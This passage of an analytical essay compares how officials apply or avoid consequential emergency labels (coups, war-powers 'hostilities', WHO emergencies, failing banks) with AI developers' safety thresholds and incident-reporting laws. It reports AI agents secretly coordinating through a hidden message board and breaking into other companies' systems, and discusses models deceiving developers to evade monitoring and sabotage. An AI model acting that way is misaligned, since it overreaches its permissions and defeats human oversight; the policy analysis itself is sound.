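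More than 50,000 American service members were still in the region, and the navy had been blockading Iran's ports since 13 April. On 19 April American forces had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that the resolution also applies when involvement in hostilities is clearly imminent, which was hard to deny while Trump was threatening to resume the attack at any moment.

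Earlier presidents had made similar arguments. Joe Biden treated rounds of air strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria as separate episodes, each with its own 60 days. But Anderson notes that presidents had mostly kept this argument for actions they could plausibly call independent of each other. Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* observes that Trump could have taken the 30-day extension or refused to comply on the ground that the resolution was unconstitutional. By declaring the hostilities over, he avoided both the commitment to withdraw that came with the extension and the fight with Congress, and perhaps the courts, that open defiance would have invited.

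Ten days before the letter, the State Department had published a legal memo describing the conflict as "ongoing". The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces it. Critics said that the attack of February 2026 was a new use of force that needed its own justification under international law. The department replied that the same armed conflict had continued since at least June 2025, when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. It argued that the eight-month pause had lacked the "stability" and "permanence" needed to end the conflict.

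POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped*, a commentary by a group that monitors the US government, calls attention to the mismatch. The administration treated eight months of quiet as war and 24 days of ceasefire as the end of hostilities. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because international law and the War Powers Resolution use different tests, but both tests depend on what the two sides are doing. The first position spared the administration from having to justify the attack anew in April, and the second spared it from having to stop in May. Ordinary legal caution would not explain this difference.

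In June both houses of Congress voted to direct Trump to end the war. This was the first time they had done so under the 1973 procedure, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026). The measure did not go to Trump for signature, so it was probably not binding, and the Senate rejected a binding version the next day, as Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports.

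American strikes resumed on 7 July, and three days later Trump sent Congress a new notice. O'Brien, Shane and Satter (2026), in *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran*, wrote that this gave the administration another 60 days. The 60 days ended in early September. On 24 September the Senate rejected another war powers resolution that the House had passed, according to Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war* (2026). Two months later Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, described the administration as still pursuing the war.

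The Pentagon also applied the new classification to casualties. POGO cites a *Washington Post* report that the Pentagon had moved four deaths and more than 200 injuries since 7 July from the original operation to "overseas operations", which could affect the wounded soldiers' care and benefits.

Most military operations end too soon for the deadline to matter, so the arguments over the word "hostilities" come from the few that last longer. Just Security describes a review of nearly 40 reports to Congress about operations that presidents justified as responding to a threat or protecting or rescuing Americans. Thirty of these operations were over within two days, before the report was due.

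### Health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that took its present form in 2005, the WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who makes the decision and has no deadline. The declaration requires only that the director-general issue temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore.

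The health emergency label has few legal consequences. But the WHO's member states expect other countries to respond to it by closing borders and cancelling flights, which the International Health Regulations discourage but do not effectively prevent.

#### Ebola in 2014

The WHO announced an outbreak of Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014. The disease had spread to Liberia by the end of March and reached Sierra Leone in May. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement, when the organisation had counted 1,711 cases and 932 deaths in four countries.

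Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior staff had discussed a declaration in early June. Some of their reasons for waiting were unrelated to whether the outbreak met the definition. They said a declaration could anger the African governments concerned, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. A memo to Chan on 10 June warned that affected countries might see a declaration, or even a meeting of the expert committee, as "a hostile act".

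Their fear of economic damage had some basis. An independent panel that reviewed the WHO's response in 2015 found that nearly a quarter of member states imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended. But the panel also found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. It recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that the WHO could warn governments before declaring a full emergency.

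The committee's acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, gave the same reasoning openly during a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June 2019, after the committee had advised for the third time against declaring an emergency, he told reporters that there was nothing to gain by a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. The WHO declared an emergency in July, almost a year after the outbreak began.

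#### COVID-19 and the 2024 amendments

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. According to the published statement, several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because the label was "restrictive and binary", meaning that it allowed no intermediate level of warning. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China.

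This was far quicker than in 2014. An independent panel on the pandemic concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have made the declaration by 22 January, eight days before he did. Some of the committee's hesitation was probably sincere, since human-to-human spread outside China was only beginning to appear.

The longer delay came after the declaration. The panel found that most governments did not respond forcefully and spent February waiting to see what would happen. Many acted only around 11 March, when Tedros first called the outbreak a "pandemic", a word with no legal status under the regulations. Rising cases in Italy and elsewhere must explain much of the change, but the sequence shows that an official label with legal standing may produce little action.

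In June 2024 the WHO's member states amended the regulations and added a "pandemic emergency". It must first meet the definition of the existing emergency. In addition, a communicable disease must

- have spread widely within several countries, or be at high risk of doing so
- exceed the capacity of their health systems, or be at high risk of doing so
- cause substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so
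- require rapid, fair and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society

The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

The new label sits above the old one, although the reviewers of the Ebola response had asked for a level below it. Negotiators considered an early alert of that kind but left it out, so a director-general who finds the existing emergency label too drastic still has no milder formal one. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers will make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as donations. The details depend on an annex that governments had yet to negotiate. If they bring it into force, companies and the countries that host them will have a financial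 reason to argue that an outbreak is not a pandemic emergency.

### Failing banks

In the 1980s American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover. Many took bigger risks and lost more, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In response, Congress tried to remove the regulators' discretion with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which created a system called prompt corrective action.

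The label depends on a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. Regulators calculate it mainly from the accounts each bank files every quarter. The table shows two of the ratios they use. One compares total capital with risk-weighted assets. The other, the leverage ratio, compares the safest form of capital with total assets. A bank that falls short on any one ratio drops to the lower category.

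| Category | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Further steps, such as selling shares or replacing managers, and limits on executives' pay |
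| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Closure or a government takeover within 90 days |

At the last stage, the regulator can choose another course only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, agrees. The two agencies must reconsider that decision every 90 days. If the bank is still in the lowest category after about nine months, the regulator must close it unless both agencies certify that it is viable and meets other conditions.

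The financial crisis of 2008 was the first severe test. In a joint 2011 review, the inspectors general of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer found that regulators had closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. This was a success, because regulators had avoided closing banks in the 1980s.

But it did little to limit the losses. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported the same year that every bank that failed after prompt corrective action for lack of capital had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process. According to the inspectors general, the main reason is that capital falls well after a bank's problems begin. A bank reports a loss only after it accepts that a borrower will not repay, and by then the loan may have been bad for a year or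 more. Regulators had usually noticed the problems earlier, but the required steps did not begin until the bank's capital ratios fell.

Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, was still well capitalised by these measures when regulators closed it on 25 September 2008. Customers had withdrawn more than $16 billion in under two weeks. Silicon Valley Bank also counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023. It held bonds worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed. That loss was nearly as large as its equity, but the rules let the bank exclude it when calculating its capital.

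Nobody needed to exploit these weaknesses in the measure deliberately, but IndyMac, a California savings bank, kept its "well capitalised" label by backdating a payment. In May 2008 its auditors concluded that it had too little capital to have qualified at the end of March. Its parent company then paid in $18 million, and a senior official at its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, allowed the bank to record the money as if it had arrived in March. IndyMac could therefore go on taking brokers' deposits without permission. It failed on 11 July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general uncovered the backdating and found that the regulator had accepted similar entries at other savings banks.

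### Comparing the four labels

The table sets the rules beside what officials did.

| Label | Who applies it | What it requires | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | State Department | An end to most aid to the government | Thailand, same day; Myanmar, 1 day; Gabon, 54 days; Niger, 76 days; Egypt, never |
| Hostilities | The president | Withdrawal after 60 days, unless Congress approves | Iran, reported after 2 days and declared over at the deadline; never accepted for Libya or the boat strikes |
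| International health emergency | WHO director-general | Recommendations that do not bind governments | Ebola in West Africa, 138 days; COVID-19, 30 days |
| Critically undercapitalised bank | Regulator, using the bank's accounts | Closure within 90 days | Usually closed on time, after most of the losses |

#### Cost and avoidance

Coups offer the best test of whether officials avoid a label more when using it means sacrificing more, because the law was nearly the same each time while the aid and military access at stake varied greatly. Delays were generally longer where more was at stake, with Thailand and Myanmar at the low end and Egypt at the high end. Egypt and Thailand are especially useful to compare because the same secretary of state applied the label to Thailand, where the legal case was weaker but less was at stake, and not to Egypt. However, higher stakes can also lengthen delays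 without any avoidance, since there are more officials to consult and more diplomacy to attempt.

The WHO's record shows that officials' decisions about a label depend on the consequences they expect, whatever the law requires. The WHO's recommendations are not binding, yet in 2014 its staff feared how other governments would react if it declared a health emergency. Those reactions would have harmed the economies of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and angering these countries would also have hurt the WHO, which depends on its members' cooperation. Christopher's State Department was in a similar position, since its lawyers had advised that "genocide" created no legal duty.

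For hostilities, the timing of presidents' objections to the word is more informative than the number of cases. They promptly sent the first report on Libya, the boats and Iran, because reporting constrained them little. When the 60 days ran out, they disputed that the word applied or declared that it no longer did.

#### Measured triggers

A numerical threshold can stop an official from refusing to decide. A bank regulator could not do what the State Department did over Egypt, because a bank with a capital ratio below 2 per cent is critically undercapitalised whether or not anyone wants to say so. Regulators obeyed the rule at that stage even though closures were costly and unpopular. Cole and White estimated that delay was still expensive in that crisis. Much of the delay came before the ratios fell.

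Pressure to avoid the label also shifted to the figures used to calculate the ratio. The $18 million at IndyMac is the clearest example, but banks can also use subtler methods, such as delaying when they recognize bad loans. Avoiding the label this way takes more effort than staying silent and leaves evidence for an auditor to find, so a measured trigger probably reduces avoidance without ending it. It also leads to errors when the number is a poor guide to the danger, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank.

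The War Powers Resolution also sets a precise number, a limit of 60 days. The dispute moved to the meaning of "hostilities", the one part of the rule that Congress had left undefined, and then to whether a ceasefire had stopped the count. In both areas of law, people with an interest in the answer avoided the label wherever they still had room for judgment.

#### Cases that do not fit

Officials have sometimes applied a label despite its consequences. The State Department made its coup finding on Niger while the United States still wanted to keep its base there, although it waited until there was little hope of restoring Bazoum. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, although his committee had opposed it by nine to six. The WHO also moved quickly to declare its first emergency under the present regulations, over swine flu in April 2009. That June it declared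 a pandemic, which activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccine. Critics later accused the WHO of raising a false alarm because the disease was milder than many had feared.

Officials have also avoided a label that would have had almost no practical effect. When Zimbabwe's army forced Robert Mugabe from the presidency in November 2017, other laws already prohibited the aid that section 7008 would have stopped. The State Department still did not call it a coup. It had a genuine legal reason, because it had said that Mugabe's last election did not reflect the will of the voters, so he was arguably not "duly elected". Many people in Zimbabwe and abroad were also glad to see him go, and calling his removal a coup would have meant condemning the men who carried it out.

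## AI emergency categories and the actions they require

AI developers and legislators have also begun to give dangerous situations official names and attach duties to them. Developers publish safety frameworks that list capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they will add safeguards, report, or hold a model back. Laws in California, New York and the European Union specify incidents that developers must report. Researchers, campaigners and some of the companies have proposed further categories that would apply across borders. Most of the categories in force lead to a report or more safeguards, and very few require anyone to stop.

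### Anthropic's safety framework

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes the commitments in the history it reviews.

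Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the first safety framework in September 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

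- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical or biological weapons.** A model could stand in for the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit in order to design a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19.
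- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** AI could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields that affect international security. For now Anthropic tests only for research on AI itself, because faster progress there could quickly bring on the other dangers.

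Anthropic will treat the automated research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. To judge the second condition, it compares the pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

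In an example from Anthropic, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

At this threshold Anthropic plans to take several steps:

- research into unusually strong security
- complete logs of its important AI development work, with AI systems searching them for threats from staff or from other AI systems
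- systematic tests of its models' behaviour
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do
- published reports on all this, which at least one independent expert reviews

None of these steps halts development or deployment, which Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay as long as necessary unless it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it continues.

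These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so. It says it made the change because a developer that stops alone may let the least careful companies set the pace. It still recommends much stricter precautions for the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap matters in practice because, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold.

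### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines two levels by the kind of harm a model could cause. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one at the Critical level could create entirely new ones. The company tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

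Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must do so during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of senior safety staff recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In September 2026, the company designated a model Critical for the first time because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human guidance (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

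*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a commentary, quotes the rule for models rated Critical in the self-improvement category. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

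OpenAI's threshold requires much faster progress than Anthropic's. If normal progress were ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, five times the normal rate would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in one year, compared with 81-fold for Anthropic's threshold. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines, but OpenAI's duty is stronger and would take effect later.

OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September it proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any large reinforcement learning run, a late stage of training, before continuing it (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). By November it required one review before staff could use a new research model and another before the model's release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier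 AI risk*). These reviews apply at each stage of a model's life, so they can begin without anyone declaring that a threshold has been crossed.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The third version of its framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches one of the two research levels if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Before releasing a model at a critical level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. For the research levels, it also reviews one before its own staff use the model on a large scale. Google's own managers judge the safety case,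 and if they reject it, the company should not release the model.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. They measure written commitments rather than behaviour, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. On pausing development, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which give outsiders no way to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Most also left unclear who could make or veto the decision to pause.

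### Incident reports under the law

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or copies or changes them, and this leads to harm such as death or bodily injury.
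2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

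*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the law's thresholds as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage to property above $1 billion. These figures define "catastrophic risk", not "critical safety incident". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The figures therefore apply to only part of the reporting duty, and a single death caused by loss of control is reportable.

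California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework. A clear voluntary promise to halt could therefore become enforceable, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as breaking a framework.

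New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law after changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". It means that an AI system has directly or indirectly caused one of these:

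- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for disruption to infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

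The Commission can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 it has also been able to make them restrict or withdraw a model. This is the strongest power in any of the three laws, because a public authority can use it against a company's wishes. But a serious incident does not oblige the Commission to use it.

In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary safety accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering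 whether to make the commitments binding.

### Red lines and cross-border escalation

A red line is an ability or use of AI that governments would forbid outright. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons because no safeguard would make them acceptable. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Crossing a red line would by definition require a halt, but somebody would still have to determine that a developer had crossed it.

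Gomez and colleagues propose that officials apply eight criteria, in order, to decide whether an incident in one country needs an international response. The first two exclude incidents that AI did not help to cause and those that existing law exempts, such as military uses. The third requires immediate escalation if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, its weights have leaked, or its developer has lost control of it, even if no one has been harmed. The fourth groups incidents that share a cause. The rest cover the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, permanent damage that affects other countries, and near misses. Depending on the assessment, officials escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard the case.

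When the criteria were tried on ten cases, five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI, and two led to alerts. The other three were discarded, among them an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. Escalation here would mean coordination between governments, which would not by itself stop a developer from doing anything.

### A declared emergency over AI research

AI systems already help build their successors by writing code and running experiments. If they came to do most of this work, each generation could build a better one faster than the last, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. A shortage of computing power or data might stall it, but otherwise several years of progress could happen within months. Governments would then have little time to respond, and the developer might be the only one who knew it was happening.

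One option is to let a designated body declare an emergency. Governments would agree beforehand on who would make the declaration and on a test for when AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply. Once the body declared an emergency, governments would have to meet within a fixed number of days, and developers might have to stop training larger models until the meeting decided what to do. The declaration would trigger a duty to act, much as officials in 1994 understood the word "genocide" to do, but this duty would be written down.

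None of the laws and company frameworks described above provides for such a declaration, but some recent proposals contain parts of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among his principles for legislation. These limits would apply continuously, without anyone having to declare an emergency. Amodei also welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could carry a warning but would not oblige either government to act on it.

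*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not define the first limit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports government intervention to keep safety in step with capabilities and promises more detailed proposals.

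### The categories compared

The table includes the main categories in force and three of the proposals.

| Category | Who applies it | Test | What must follow | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | Anthropic | AI could replace its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | **Safeguards and reports**; a halt only in two competitive situations | Anthropic |
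| OpenAI: High | OpenAI's leadership | Could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm | **No release** until the company has reduced the risk | OpenAI and waiting customers |
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | OpenAI's leadership | Superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | **Halt** to development until the company has specified safeguards | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | Google DeepMind | Tests for dangerous abilities | **No release** until the company accepts a safety case | Google and waiting customers |
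| California: critical safety incident | The developer, subject to the attorney general | Four kinds of event | **Report** within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The developer |
| New York: the same, from 2027 | The developer, subject to a state office | Close to California's | **Report** within 72 hours | The developer |
| EU: serious incident | The developer, subject to the Commission | Four kinds of harm | **Report** without undue delay; the Commission may restrict the model | The developer and its European customers |
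| Proposed cross-border escalation | Not settled | Eight criteria | **Coordination** between governments | Governments |
| Proposed shared limits on AI ability | Not settled | Agreed measures of ability | **Halt** until developers show adequate safeguards | All participating developers |
| Declared emergency over AI research | Not settled | Sharp speeding-up of AI research by AI | **Meeting** of governments, perhaps with a halt | Developers and governments |

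In every AI emergency category already in force, the company that first applies the label also bears most of the resulting burden. The State Department would have borne less of the burden of using the word "genocide" in 1994, since any troops or armoured vehicles for Rwanda would have come from the Pentagon.

### Measurable categories and those that need judgement

A category is measurable if two people with the same data would agree on what belongs in it. The best examples in AI law are thresholds for computing power. California's rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Engineers can estimate these totals fairly well, but regulators use them to decide which companies the rules cover, and they do not show whether anything has gone wrong.

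Gomez and colleagues found that the tests for an emergency are often either too vague or too narrow. The EU's reference to obligations that protect fundamental rights is too vague for an engineer to apply. Someone would first have to list the obligations, decide what breaks each one, and work out how a breach would appear in a developer's data. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear but leave out serious incidents below them. Their example is a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. The figures define only catastrophic risk, but the other routes to a report mostly require bodily injury or death, so they don't cover this attack either. As a middle course, they point to EU rules on computer failures at financial firms, which combine several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

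Applying a numerical threshold can also require judgement. It is easy to count 50 victims after an attack, but "catastrophic risk" is about what is foreseeable, and two experts may disagree about that. Anthropic's doubling threshold has the same difficulty, because it requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 the company decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was making research dramatically faster but overall progress was steady or slowing. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold that month.

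The three companies' tests for accelerated AI research differ enough that the same year of progress could count as an emergency at one company and not at another. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of progress for which AI is plausibly responsible, OpenAI for five times the pace of 2024, and Google DeepMind for progress "substantially" faster than in the past.

The commentary on OpenAI's red line recommends a simpler test. Developers would halt once an independent body found that a model had a time horizon of two months on METR's measure, meaning that it could complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two months. This would remove most of the argument over causes. But the test would be expensive to run, because evaluators would need many tasks of that length, and it could miss a model that speeds up research by doing thousands of short tasks well. OpenAI's leaders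 have suggested also using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is even easier to measure but less directly related to the danger. Bank regulators had a similar problem with capital ratios, which they could calculate exactly but which fell too late to give warning.

A rule that waits for proof of injury may never apply, because even a measurable injury can go unseen. For example, a developer may notice that someone has copied a model's weights but will rarely learn what the thieves did with them. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm has been confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. They consider California's rule on deceptive models the only trigger in the California and EU laws that works this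 way. The EU's code of practice comes close, since its five-day deadline for a serious security breach does not depend on an injury.

Some harms build up without any single serious incident. At its peak, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images of people an hour. Gomez and colleagues would assess the combined harm of such images, and they escalated the case. But the harm reached only level 3 of 5 in each category on their written scale, and escalation should start at level 4, so they too relied on judgement.

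One proposal for harms that never stop is to watch for an abnormal change in their rate, as banks do with fraud losses. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Under this approach, a sudden rise in that figure would trigger an alarm, but its current level would not. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. Anthropic instead tracks conversations in which Claude might severely weaken a user's ability to think and act independently, so nobody can add or compare the two companies' figures.

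## Whether AI emergency categories would be avoided in the same way

AI developers have already applied several of their own emergency labels, including one that delayed an important product. American officials did nothing comparable over Rwanda. But these companies also write the thresholds, run most of the tests, and can change both. The disputes of 2026 have mostly been about how they have done these things.

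### Why a company or government might avoid the label

A company that declares its own model dangerous has to pay for safeguards and delay sales while its competitors carry on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and said that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and a long delay could have put investors off.

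Christopher had no rival government that stood to gain if the United States called the killing in Rwanda genocide, but an AI company's competitors could gain if it declared an emergency. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that if one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable threshold, the others come under pressure to match it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors offer, so standards could fall across the industry without any company rewriting its rules.

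A government would be under similar pressure, because declaring an emergency over AI research would hold back its own companies while foreign ones continued. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August 2026 that it was important to start building tools for coordinating slowdowns across companies and countries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Until such tools exist, each government has to decide alone whether to declare an emergency.

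Companies also control most of the evidence. In 1994, relief workers and journalists were reporting from Rwanda regardless of what Washington called the killing, but few outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model. Sometimes the company itself does not know enough. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months through a message board that staff did not know about before the agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026.

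### Labels that developers have applied

AI developers have nonetheless declared that thresholds had been crossed, often before they were sure. They had already written down what the label meant and what they would do if it applied, which no American official had done for "genocide" in 1994. The table lists the main cases.

| When | Label | How sure the company was | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
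| May 2025 | Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons (Claude Opus 4) | Provisional, as a precaution | Stronger safeguards |
| August 2025 | OpenAI: High for biology (GPT-5) | No definitive evidence | Safeguards for a High model |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: High for cyberattacks (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Could not rule it out | Added safeguards, and a dispute over whether it owed more |
| April 2026 | OpenAI: High for cyberattacks (GPT-5.5) | Test results met the definition | Added safeguards and a trusted-access programme |
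| August to September 2026 | OpenAI: Critical for cyberattacks (Astra) | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it | Paused work and a delayed, restricted release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: automated research | Told investors that it had met the threshold | A duty to add safeguards and publish reports |

In April 1994 the State Department said it was not using the word "genocide" because it needed more facts. In four of these six cases, however, the developers applied the label because they did not know enough to reject it. A company that applies a label on weak evidence probably does not find the attached duty very burdensome.

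A label can also be good for business, because customers take it as a sign that a model is powerful. OpenAI was trying to regain its lead in AI coding when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach High for cyberattacks. A company's readiness to apply the lower labels is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Clinton's officials had no such advantage to gain from using the word "genocide".

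#### OpenAI's pauses

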